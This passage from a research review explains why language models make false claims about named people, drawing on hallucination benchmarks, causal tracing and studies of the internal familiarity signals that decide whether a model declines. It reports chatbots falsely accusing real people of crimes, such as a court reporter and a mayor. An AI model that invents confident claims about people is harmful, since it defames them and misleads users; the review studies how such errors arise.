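Karpowicz uses "hallucination" to mean excess confidence, so a hallucination in this sense can be true. Karpowicz acknowledges that the theorems do not show that an output must be false, or that failure is inevitable for every model or on every question. A false accusation could therefore be avoidable even where the theorems hold.

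Comparing a model to an auction is also debatable. The theorem behind the comparison comes from economics, where bidders have private information and may gain by misreporting it. Training adjusts all the attention heads together to reduce a single measure of error, so they may not behave like rival bidders. In the transformer version, the amount of excess confidence depends on how one divides the model into components, and Karpowicz accepts that when the components agree, measuring their contributions differently can remove the conflict. Holmen's case may not meet the auction theorem's condition, because the components may have held no facts about him to compete over.

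Most importantly, the theorems allow a model to abstain. In Karpowicz's example, a model is asked about the outcome of trade talks when it has information about the talks but not about how they ended. It can truthfully describe the talks and add that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz counts this as a sacrifice because a user may find the answer unsatisfying, but that is a minor drawback when the question is whether a named person committed a crime.

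### How often current models guess

The company Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess when they don't know the answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced its test in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and business. In the first results, all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). The company revised the test in October 2026 and says the new version has 3,000 open-ended questions, each asked once, and that models cannot search the web.

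Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the hallucination rate as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect}}{\text{incorrect} + \text{partial} + \text{not attempted}}$$

If a model gets 60 of 100 questions right, gets 10 wrong and declines 30, its hallucination rate is 25% (10 of the 40 questions it didn't get right), although only 10% of its responses are wrong.

Results for leading models differ greatly. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon at high reasoning effort, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, both at maximum effort.

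A model can know a great deal and still have a high hallucination rate. The company also publishes a net score, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones. All the shares of wrong answers below, the share of correct answers for Opus 5.5 and the hallucination rate for Claude Fable 5.2 are approximate figures derived from that score.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
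| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | 48% | 2% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 58% | 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 65% | 17% | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum effort) | 79% | 12% | 57% |

Fable 5.2 gives fewer wrong answers than Opus 5.5 because it answers more questions correctly, even though it guesses slightly more often on the rest. That rate of guessing, the hallucination rate, matters more for questions about a little-known person, because the model is unlikely to answer them correctly.

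On the older question set, which model ranks higher depends on the penalty for wrong answers. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Argon answered 50% of questions correctly with a hallucination rate of 15%, while GPT-6 Astra answered 63% correctly with a rate of 51%. Astra leads by 13 points under ordinary grading. The net score deducts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.5, and gives Argon 42 and Astra 43. With the three-point penalty for a threshold of 0.75, Argon would score about 28 and Astra about 6, assuming neither model changed its answers.

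Some leaderboards have begun to change their scoring. In its October update, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave accuracy on this test a 10% weight in its overall index of model intelligence and gave avoiding hallucination 5%. This partly addresses the complaint by Kalai and colleagues, although a correct answer still earns more credit than a well-judged refusal.

Rates among leading models range from 4% to 59%, which is strong evidence that frequent guessing is not inevitable. Developers can reduce guessing without making a model less knowledgeable. Artificial Analysis (2026) found in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, while its accuracy rose modestly. Settings seem to matter too, since Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has a rate of only 8%, so a model does not need wide knowledge to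 abstain. The scores alone do not show which training methods or settings account for these differences.

Argon answers far fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2, which may be partly because it abstains on some questions it could have answered correctly. The test cannot distinguish these from questions that Argon could not have answered. It also counts every wrong answer as a guess, including falsehoods that a model learned in training and would repeat with confidence.

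The questions cover professional and academic subjects, so the results do not measure how often models make false accusations. They also do not cover errors that a model makes when reading web pages, as in Wolf River's case. If the 4% rate also held for questions about private people, a chatbot would still give about 40,000 false answers for every million questions it failed to answer correctly, and some of those answers could be accusations.

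## How does a model recall or read facts about a person, and where does it fail?

The statistical theory explains little about errors on well-documented facts, such as Brian Hood's part in the Securency affair. Researchers study these errors by following a fact through the layers of a model. The fact can come from the model's weights or from a retrieved page, and different things go wrong in each case.

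### From a name to an answer

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) examined how two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete sentences like "Joe Montana played football as a", and found that they do so in three steps.

In the first step, MLPs in the early layers add information related to the person at the last token of the name. This is the first position where the model has the whole name, because attention heads can only bring in information from earlier tokens. Geva and colleagues observed this by passing the residual stream at that position through the model's final matrix, which turns it into a ranking of words. For Joe Montana, the top words in GPT-J included "NFL", "quarterback", "retired" and "Award". Across many subjects, close to half of the top 50 words also appeared in Wikipedia passages about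 the subject. Switching off a run of early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88%, while switching off attention heads cut it by less than 30%.

In the second step, the relation (here "played football as a") reaches the last position in the sentence, where the model will produce the next word. In the third, attention heads in the upper layers use the relation to extract one attribute from the enriched name. Geva and colleagues established this order by preventing the last position from attending to other words at chosen layers. Blocking attention to the relation words lowered the probability of the correct answer by 35% to 45%. Blocking attention to the name lowered it by up to 60%, with the largest drops at later layers.

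Extraction selects the answer from many candidates. Just before this step, the correct answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the words suggested by the enriched name. In 68% of GPT-2's sentences, the attention heads of at least one layer then moved it to first place. MLPs did the same in 31%. Some heads stored the link between subject and answer in their own weights, so a model doesn't store facts only in its MLPs.

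After the first step, the name carries many attributes, and only the later steps determine which one becomes the answer. But Geva and colleagues studied only sentences that the models completed correctly, so other experiments are needed to show where recall fails.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that measures how much one part of a model contributes to recalling a fact. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced it with sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle". The method uses three runs. The clean run processes the sentence normally. The corrupted run adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", so the model loses much of the information about the subject. The third run keeps the noise but restores one activation to its value in the clean run.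 If "Seattle" becomes likely again, that activation carried information the answer depends on.

With invented numbers, the results might look like this:

| Run | Probability of "Seattle" |
|---|---|
| Clean | 70% |
| Corrupted | 10% |
| Corrupted, with one MLP's output restored at the end of the name | 40% |
| Corrupted, with the attention output restored at the same place | 15% |

The total effect of the noise is 70 − 10 = 60 percentage points. The indirect effect of a component is the part that restoring it wins back:

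$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

This gives 30 points for the MLP and 5 for attention. Real effects are smaller. Meng and colleagues found an average total effect of 18.6 points over 1,000 statements in GPT-2 XL. The indirect effect at the last token of the name peaked at 6.6 points for middle-layer MLPs and 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the sentence, which fits the extraction step.

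A high score does not prove that a component stores the fact. Geva and colleagues cite experiments in which Hase and colleagues (2023) changed facts by editing weights outside the places where such methods locate those facts.

The components important for recall also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated the tracing on 17 models. Early MLPs were again important in GPT and LLaMA models, but early attention layers contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen. An explanation of a false claim in one model may therefore not apply to another, even if both make the same claim. The four models they present in detail have only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable weights), far fewer than a leading chatbot.

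### Two ways for recall to fail

In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2024) applied these methods to wrong answers. They gave about 80,000 fill-in-the-blank sentences, each with a single correct answer, to Llama-2, Pythia and GPT-J models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. For each wrong answer, they projected the MLP outputs at the end of the subject's name onto the vocabulary, as Geva and colleagues had done, and looked up the correct answer's rank at every layer to see whether it had ever been near the top.

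They classed a mistake as an enrichment error if the correct answer never reached the top 1% of the vocabulary, meaning the lower layers had supplied too little knowledge about the subject. If the correct answer did reach the top 1%, they classed the mistake as an extraction error, because the upper layers had failed to select it.

| | Llama-2 | Pythia | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 49.7% | 24.8% | 26.6% |
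| Enrichment errors, as a share of wrong answers | 22.1% | 30.2% | 67.3% |
| Extraction errors, as a share of wrong answers | 77.9% | 69.8% | 32.7% |

To test whether these parts of the model caused the errors, Yu and colleagues turned causal tracing around. They began with a wrong answer and added noise to the name until the model favoured the correct one. They then exchanged the outputs of single components between the two runs and measured the change in

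$$y = \log\frac{P(\text{false answer})}{P(\text{true answer})}$$

For enrichment errors, the components with the largest effect were mostly lower-layer MLPs at the subject's name. For extraction errors, they were mostly upper-layer attention heads just before the answer.

The two types also differ in ways that don't depend on the ranking. In extraction errors, the subject was strongly associated with the false answer (1.69 on a measure of similarity between the words' input vectors) and less strongly with the true one (1.17). In enrichment errors, both associations were weak, at 0.81 and 0.47. Noise in the name moved the model towards the true answer in 55% of trials for extraction errors but only 14% for enrichment errors. Yu and colleagues write that models are less certain when they make enrichment errors, but their figures show a slight difference in the opposite direction, so uncertainty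 does not reliably separate the two types.

The 1% threshold is generous. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so a correct answer ranked 320th counts as available. A stricter threshold would move some extraction errors into the other group. The causal results make it likely that both types of error exist, but their percentages depend on the threshold.

ChatGPT's false account of Hood resembles an extraction error because it linked him to the right scandal but gave him the wrong role. Its story about Holmen looks more like an enrichment error, because there was probably little about him to retrieve. Nobody has published a trace of either answer, so these explanations are unconfirmed.

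### Stored facts that newer models fail to recall

Tests of more recent models suggest that failed recall is common even when a model has stored the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They checked whether a model had stored a fact by giving it the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They tested recall with four differently worded questions, two of which reversed the subject and answer. A model counted as knowing the fact only if it answered all four correctly more than half the time.

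By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95% to 98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25% to 33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. Across models, such reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the facts a model had stored but couldn't recall directly. Models stored obscure facts almost as often as popular ones, but their recall of obscure facts was often more than 25 percentage points lower. They also had trouble with reversed questions. A model might correctly answer where the band Oasis played its first gig but fail when asked which band played its first gig at that club, even though it could pick the right band from a list.

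*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) supports the same distinction with evidence from training. Reinforcement learning that rewarded a model's own occasional correct answers made it recall facts more reliably without teaching it new ones. Before this training, the model already assigned the correct answers some probability, but too little to produce them as its first choice.

Similar failures affect claims about named people. Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming Up Authors*, asked GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 who wrote each of 9,108 academic papers. The error rate, measured as the share of all names in the true and generated lists that were false or missing, exceeded 98% for rarely cited papers and fell below 37% for highly cited ones. After a multiple-choice test, they concluded that most errors came from failing to retrieve names the models had learned. However, recognising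 a name on a short list takes less information than producing it, so the models may have only partly learned some of the names.

These tests of commercial models measure only the models' answers, so they can't show whether the fault lies in upper-layer attention heads, as Yu and colleagues found in older models. Calderon and colleagues also took all their facts from Wikipedia, which has no article on most private people, so the high storage rates are weak evidence of what a model has stored about someone like Holmen.

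### Biographies and misleading associations

Answering "Who is this person?" requires many facts at once. In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025) asked 16 models of 1 to 12 billion parameters five questions on each of 600 topics, both separately and combined into a single request. Almost all the models did better on the separate questions. In the combined answers, accuracy fell from 51% for the first fact requested to 30% for the fifth.

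Errors also came in runs. After three wrong facts in a row, the next one was correct 24% of the time, compared with 45% when no error came just before it. A false statement may lead the model to produce others that fit it, as an invented arrest could lead to an invented trial. But part of the pattern probably arises because models know some topics better than others, so one error is a sign that more will follow.

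Obaid ul Islam and colleagues then switched off components of four Qwen models one at a time to find the smallest set needed for each answer. The two sets overlapped by 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1 for facts that a model got right in both formats, and by 0.27 for facts that it got right in only one. A classifier that used several such similarity measures predicted with 76% accuracy whether a model would get a fact right in both formats. Inconsistent answers therefore tend to come with less similar sets of components, but this comparison doesn't establish that the difference causes the inconsistency. A model that correctly answers "What is Hood's profession?" may still state the wrong profession in a biography.

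Strong associations may also displace the right meaning gradually across layers. *Distributional Semantics Tracing* (Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues, 2025) calls this representational drift. The paper's method lists the words that best match the residual stream at each layer. It then replaces the prompt word that contributes most to one listed word and measures how far the probability of the other listed words falls. In one example, a small Qwen model processed a prompt in which "river" indicated that "bank" meant a riverbank. The matching words concerned rivers in earlier layers but finance in later ones, and the model's answer also concerned finance.

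The evidence that drift causes hallucination is limited. Bhatia and colleagues tested four models of at most about 1 billion parameters, mainly on ambiguous wording, and had a language model rate how faithfully each method explained the errors. Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.59 for causal tracing. A high rating from a model is weaker evidence than an intervention that corrects the answer, because a convincing explanation can still be wrong.

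### How a model misreads a page

When a chatbot searches the web, the model can copy from the retrieved text, recall facts from its weights, or mix the two. In AI Overviews and other search summaries, an error is often more likely to come from misreading the retrieved text than from faulty recall.

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which Llama-2-7B-chat had accurate text in its prompt but contradicted it or added unsupported claims. One of their measures compares each generated token with the parts of the text that an attention head focused on. Another measures how much each MLP changed the probabilities for the next word. Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 scored higher on use of the text in truthful answers than in hallucinated ones. In hallucinated answers, MLPs in the later layers added more from the weights. The heads usually focused on the relevant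 passage, but the model lost the information while generating the answer.

Sun and colleagues also disturbed the heads that specialise in copying and amplified the late MLPs. Both changes reduced the likelihood of truthful answers more than the same changes to other components did. These components therefore matter for accurate summaries, although the experiment does not show that they caused any particular error.

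A model relies more on its weights when a fact is familiar. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) tested a Llama model on text that contradicted its stored knowledge. The model followed the text 85% of the time when that knowledge was weak, but only 54% when it was strong. Some attention heads mainly pass on stored facts, and others mainly pass on text from the prompt. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) confirmed that strengthening or weakening certain heads changes how much the model relies on each source, and found that the effect varies by subject area.

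Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026), in *To Copy or Not to Copy*, shifted this balance by steering three models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They averaged activations for texts that answered a question falsely and for texts that mentioned the same false answer in an irrelevant sentence, then used the difference as a steering direction. Without steering, the models nearly always repeated a false but authoritative statement, such as one placing Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, in the Americas. Steering with a strength of 30 made Gemma2-2B return to the stored answer in up to 66% of cases on one set of questions. Steering in the opposite direction with a strength of 3 made it copy a false answer from a vague, unrelated sentence in up to 34% of cases. Inducing copying took weaker steering and worked at more positions in the prompt, but it did not succeed more often.

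The Wolf River error seems different, since the model apparently copied the allegations accurately but attached them to the wrong company.

### Keeping people and facts together

Linking each person in a text to the right facts is called binding. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) studied binding in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using texts such as "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?" A model can find the answer by position, because pie is in the second clause. It can also match the word "pie" to the name bound to it, or follow a direct pointer to "Ann" that it formed earlier. The researchers designed pairs of texts for which each mechanism would give a different answer, then copied activations from one text to the other to see which answer the model gave.

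When the text listed 20 groups of three linked items, position determined the answer near the beginning and end of the list but explained only about 20% of the results in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from neighbouring entries. The other two mechanisms partly make up for this, and a formula combining all three closely reproduced the models' probabilities. If binding fails in a long page about several lawsuits, the model could link an allegation to the wrong company because it was mentioned nearby. This is speculative, because the texts tested were lists of simple facts, not news articles.

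A model can also represent facts correctly but bind them to the wrong person. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models* (2024), changing activations along a single direction made models swap which item belonged to whom. If the same swap happened while a model was reading a court report, it could confuse the judge with the defendant and still get both names right.

Shared names make the task harder. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023) includes prompts with a Carol from Italy and a Carol from Japan, where a model has to combine name and country to find the right hobby. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024), Chiang and Lee chose 500 names, each shared by 4.6 people on average, retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each name and asked five models to write a biography from them.

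Four of the models, versions of Llama, Vicuna and Tulu, tended to merge several people into one. ChatGPT did considerably better. Llama-2-13b-chat wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, combining a swimmer's birth with a football coach's death. The passages it was given had titles that distinguished the two men. Bing's summary of the two Battles merged two people in the same way. A common accuracy score, which checks each fact separately, gave the Hanley biography 100%. When Chiang and Lee required all the facts about one apparent person to match the same real person, scores for Llama and Tulu fell by 8% to 16%. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how often current ones make the mistake.

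### The reporter whose name appears beside the crimes

These findings may explain why Copilot falsely claimed that the court reporter Martin Bernklau had committed crimes he wrote about. If his articles were in the training data, early layers might add both "journalist" and those crimes to the model's representation of his name. Court reports describe the defendant's actions at length, but their bylines seldom state the writer's profession, so the upper-layer attention heads might select a crime as the answer to "Who is he?". This would be an extraction error of the kind Yu and colleagues found, in which a false answer is more strongly associated with the name than the true one.

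This is a hypothesis. Yu and colleagues tested simple facts, such as which country a capital belongs to, and not people's roles in crimes.

An experiment with invented people could test this hypothesis. Researchers would train copies of an open model on made-up court and sports reports, with different fictional writers for each type. They would vary how often each name appeared and whether any text identified its owner as a journalist, then ask the models who each person was, without web search. The hypothesis predicts more accusations against the court reporters than the sports reporters. It also predicts that "journalist" would rank high at the end of the name even when the model went on to name a crime, and that patching upper-layer attention heads from a correct run would restore the right answer. If "journalist" never ranked high, the fault would lie in enrichment.

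Copilot may also have misread Bernklau's articles after retrieving them. To test this, researchers could put the invented articles into the prompt of a model that was not trained on them. If the model accused the reporters, memory of the articles could not be the cause. Researchers could then use patching to check whether the model had bound the defendant's actions to the name in the byline.

None of these studies ran either experiment, and it is unclear whether anyone else has. A positive result would show that the error can arise this way. To show that it did in Bernklau's case, researchers would also need Copilot's weights and any pages it retrieved.

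## How does a model judge whether it knows a person?

A model that can't recall a fact about someone can still avoid a false claim by declining to answer. To decline only when it should, it needs an internal signal that separates people it has learned about from people it hasn't. Researchers have found such signals in several models and shown that these signals influence whether a model declines. However, the signals mostly track how familiar a name is, and a model can be familiar with a name without having learned the fact the user wants.

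### Features for familiar and unfamiliar names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for this signal in Gemma 2, a family of open models from Google, in *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024). They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They classed an entity as known to a model if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They dropped the cases in between.

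They then used sparse autoencoders to break down the activations at the last token of each name. They scored every feature by the share of known names that activated it, minus the share of unknown names that did:

$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

A feature that responded to 90% of known names and 5% of unknown ones would score 0.85. To find features for unknown names, the researchers instead subtracted the rate for known names from the rate for unknown ones. A feature might work for athletes but not for songs, so they judged each feature by its lowest score across the four types of entity. The best features were in the middle layers.

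The top "known" feature responded to LeBron James and "Yellow Submarine". The top "unknown" feature responded to a made-up player called Wilson Brown, to "Turquoise Submarine" and to the misspelling "Michael Joordan". Unknown-entity features were also more active on 283 real songs released after the models' training data ended, which suggests that these features track whether a model has learned about something, rather than whether it exists.

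To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the 2-billion-parameter chat model 100 questions about unknown entities, with and without steering. Without steering, it declined some of them. When they raised the unknown-entity feature, it declined almost all of them. When they altered the weights so that no component could write in that feature's direction, refusals fell sharply. Raising the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly.

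There is less evidence that steering can make a model decline questions about famous people or invent facts about unknown ones. The paper illustrates each effect with one example. Raising the unknown-entity feature made the model decline a question about a well-known basketball player. Raising the known-entity feature made it invent an answer about Wilson Brown, whom it had previously declined to discuss. The steering was also strong, adding a vector about twice as long as the residual stream vector. Steering had weaker effects on refusal in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

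The sparse autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their features also affected whether the chat model refused to answer. This suggests that post-training linked refusal to a recognition signal the model had already learned in pretraining.

The same features affect recall. Attention heads in the upper layers extract the requested attribute from a person's name, as Geva and colleagues found in older models. In Gemma 2, these heads attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Raising the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and raising the known-entity feature increased it. If these features misclassify a person, they could therefore impair the model's recall as well as its decision to answer.

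### How Claude 3.5 Haiku declines by default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) uses attribution graphs to trace a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. The graphs gave the researchers satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The first example was an unfamiliar name, Michael Batkin. The model completed the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "pickleball". When asked in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a definitive record of him. Post-training had made the model more careful in chats.

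In the attribution graph for the chat question, features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features has a stronger effect and pushes it towards an apology. Features that respond to almost any chat question activate the "can't answer" group, so the model appears to decline by default. Features for unfamiliar names also push the model towards an apology, and they too seem to be on by default whenever a name appears.

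The researchers then asked which sport Michael Jordan plays. His name activated features specific to him, which activated "known answer" and "known entity" features. These suppressed the "can't answer" group, and the model answered "Basketball". On this account, the model declines to answer about Batkin because nothing suppresses the "can't answer" features, which are active by default, so it does not need to detect that it is ignorant about him.

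Steering experiments supported this explanation. When Lindsey and colleagues strengthened the known-answer features during the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they weakened those features during the question about Jordan, the model sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of a sport.

The researchers next asked the model to name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors. It declined, and none of the known-answer features were active. When the researchers increased the activity of these features, the model invented an answer, and the effect grew with larger increases. But when they asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write.

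| Name | Question | Did recognition suppress the default? | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Which sport does he play? | No | Declined |
| Michael Jordan | Which sport does he play? | Yes | Basketball (correct) |
| Josh Batson | Name one of his papers | No | Declined |
| Andrej Karpathy | Name one of his papers | Apparently, though the features were only weakly active | A paper by other people |

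Several of the features that responded to Jordan also responded to Karpathy, though more weakly. When the researchers substantially reduced the activity of these features, the "can't answer" features became more active, and eventually the model declined to answer. The model probably recognised Karpathy's name, which suppressed its default of declining even though it could not recall a paper of his. Once it had begun to answer, a famous paper on the right subject was a plausible guess.

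Raising the unfamiliar-name features did not make the model decline the question about Jordan, although the proposed mechanism suggests that it should. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity, so they can show that a feature is able to change an answer, but not how much it contributes at its usual level. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. This limitation matters most in the Karpathy example, because the features there were weak and something else may have helped to suppress the refusal.

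### Recognising a name without knowing the fact

The Karpathy example is a single prompt, but Brzezinka (2026) found the same gap between familiarity and knowledge on a larger scale. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* tested four versions of Bielik, a family of models built for Polish, on the names of 42 famous athletes, 42 real but obscure ones and 42 invented ones, along with similar sets of cities, writers and musicians. Each prompt asked in Polish for one sentence saying who or what the name referred to.

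Before the model generated anything, Brzezinka measured how widely activity was spread across the neurons in each MLP. One measure was the inverse participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{IPR} = \sum_i p_i^2, \qquad p_i = \frac{a_i^2}{\sum_j a_j^2}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$, and $p_i$ is its share of the total squared activity. The ratio would be 1 if one neuron accounted for the whole total, and 0.01 if 100 neurons contributed equally. Activity was more spread out when the name was unfamiliar.

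The table shows how well the better of two such measures separated famous athletes from invented ones. The score is the probability that the measure correctly ranks a random pair of one famous and one invented athlete, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The other columns count the famous athletes for whom all five of a model's answers were correct. A language model judged the answers, using strict instructions for one count and more lenient instructions for the other.

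| Bielik model | Separates famous from invented names | All answers correct (strict) | All answers correct (lenient) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.95 | 0 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| 4.5 billion | 0.98 | 2 of 42 | 16 of 42 |
| 7 billion | 0.96 | 10 of 42 | 24 of 42 |
| 11 billion | 0.97 | 19 of 42 | 33 of 42 |

The smallest model separated the names almost as well as the largest, but answered far less accurately. Both judges' results show this trend, though the strict judge's somewhat overstate the problem because it could fail an answer for being cut off at the length limit. In a typical error, a model identified a famous athlete correctly but then invented an achievement, such as a world championship for the footballer Robert Lewandowski, who never won one.

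The measures of spread did not reliably distinguish correct answers from false ones for the famous athletes. They could indicate that a model had never encountered a name, but not that it was about to give a false detail about someone whose name was familiar.

A signal for the missing fact itself may exist, but the evidence is weaker. Ferrando and colleagues searched a small Gemma chat model for features that differed between questions it went on to answer correctly and questions it got wrong. The best feature scored 0.73 on the same scale. In ordinary text, it responded to passages about undisclosed or uncertain information, such as a report that the cause of a fire was still under investigation. But they left basketball players out of this test because the model declined almost every question about them, so the result does not cover people.

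Accusations often concern this kind of missing detail. A model may recognise a mayor's name and associate it with a bribery scandal without having stored whether he was a defendant or a witness. If recognising the name is enough to suppress the default, nothing in this mechanism stops the model from guessing his role. Possible examples are ChatGPT's claim that Brian Hood went to prison and the *Washington Post* article it invented about Jonathan Turley.

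### Models that almost never decline

A recognition signal is useful only if the model acts on it. Brzezinka collected 2,520 answers about athletes from the four Bielik models, and 1,680 of them were about people who were obscure or did not exist. The models hedged once and declined to answer twice, and both refusals came from the largest model.

The instruction to answer in one sentence may have discouraged refusals, but it can't be the whole explanation. Under the same instruction, Google's Gemma-4-12B declined all five times for 28 of the 42 obscure athletes and 24 of the 42 invented ones, but for only 7 of the famous ones. A smaller Gemma 4 model did not consistently decline for anyone. So whether a model declines seems to depend on its training as well as what its activations contain.

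In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) extended the work to twelve models from four families. The dataset had 1,200 real Polish people and places, divided into ten equal groups by Wikipedia page views, and 240 invented names. Probes could separate real names from invented ones in every family. Three of the four models checked for refusals (Bielik-11B, Qwen3-14B and PLLuM-12B) never declined to answer in 1,600 responses each. Gemma-4-12B declined 52% to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but 3% for cities. Brzezinka reads this as caution specific to biographies. If so, developers can train a model to be more careful about people than about other subjects.

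The follow-up also gives stronger evidence that familiarity can control refusal. Brzezinka steered Gemma-4-12B at one layer with the difference between its average activations for well-known athletes and for obscure or invented ones.

| Athletes | Declined without steering | Steering towards | Declined with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known | 24% | Unfamiliar | 100% |
| Obscure or invented | 73% | Familiar | 0% |

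When the model stopped declining, it wrote fluent biographies of people it knew nothing about. Adding random directions at the same strength never made it decline and often made its output nonsensical. The vectors that produced these results were about 39% and 13% as long as the residual-stream vector. They were much smaller than the ones Ferrando and colleagues used, but they were added at every position while the model was generating.

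The test covered one model and 42 athletes in each group, and the direction came from the same athletes it was tested on. It shows that a familiarity direction can switch refusal on and off, but not that the model normally uses that direction to judge familiarity. A second direction, in a later layer, reduced refusals about unfamiliar athletes from 73% to 36% but had no effect on refusals about well-known ones. Judging familiarity and deciding to decline may therefore be partly separate steps, which would explain how a model can judge a person unfamiliar without declining to answer.

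### Which people models recognise

Both Polish studies used names that the researcher had sorted by fame. Li and Shi (2026), in *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, measured directly how many models recognise a given person. They tested 36 models on 4,685 people, products, papers and other entities. They gave each model a name and a short description, such as a job and an employer, and told it to reply "unknown" if it did not recognise the entity. Another model checked whether the answer contained at least one specific, correct fact that nobody could have guessed from the description. An entity's NameRank is the share of the 36 models whose answers contained such a fact.

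| Group | Average NameRank |
|---|---|
| Nobel laureates in physics, 2000–2023 | 98% |
| Originators of named AI methods | 65% |
| Computer science faculty | 55% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| Authors listed on OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 9% |

Scores for invented people were about 1%, so the judge rarely counted a lucky guess as knowledge. Rewording the question or asking it in Chinese hardly changed the results.

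Models often recognise a piece of work better than the person who made it. Tianshou, a software library, scored 78%, while its creator, Jiayi Weng, scored 22%. None of the answers about Tianshou mentioned Weng. News events also scored well, and even the 10% with the fewest Wikipedia readers averaged 61%. A model may therefore have more information about a scandal than about the people involved, and would then have to guess who did what. Li and Shi never asked about individuals' roles in the events, so they did not test this.

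On average, models declined to answer more often for groups they recognised less, but some of the 36 models never declined and always produced a confident biography. The paper does not name them and gives the figures for each model only in its released data. It reports that the few false passes for invented entities came mostly from smaller open models, while leading models almost always declined or gave no specific facts.

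In the main dataset, 84,518 answers showed recognition. Another 43,831, about a third of all non-refusals, showed no evidence of recognition. Not all of these were false, since an answer that merely repeated the description also failed. The questions covered products and papers as well as people. The models gave these answers even though they were explicitly allowed to say "unknown", and many ordinary questions do not include that option.

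Asking a model how well it knows someone is a poor substitute for testing it. Li and Shi showed three leading models pairs of entities and asked which one they knew more about. Each model's rankings closely followed how many of the 36 models recognised each entity, but had almost no correlation with how well that model had described the entities it knew. The scoring of the descriptions may explain part of this mismatch, because Li and Shi say it does not measure depth of knowledge consistently across entities. The three models' rankings also agreed with one another far more than with the models' own performance, which suggests that the rankings reflect general fame.

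### Vaguer answers as an alternative to refusal

A person who is unsure of a detail can give a less specific answer instead of refusing. Someone who doesn't know that the cyclist Allan Peiper was born in the Australian state of Victoria could say that he was born in Australia. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, asked whether models do the same. The title refers to the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that cooperative speakers give as much information as the listener needs but assert only what they have grounds to believe.

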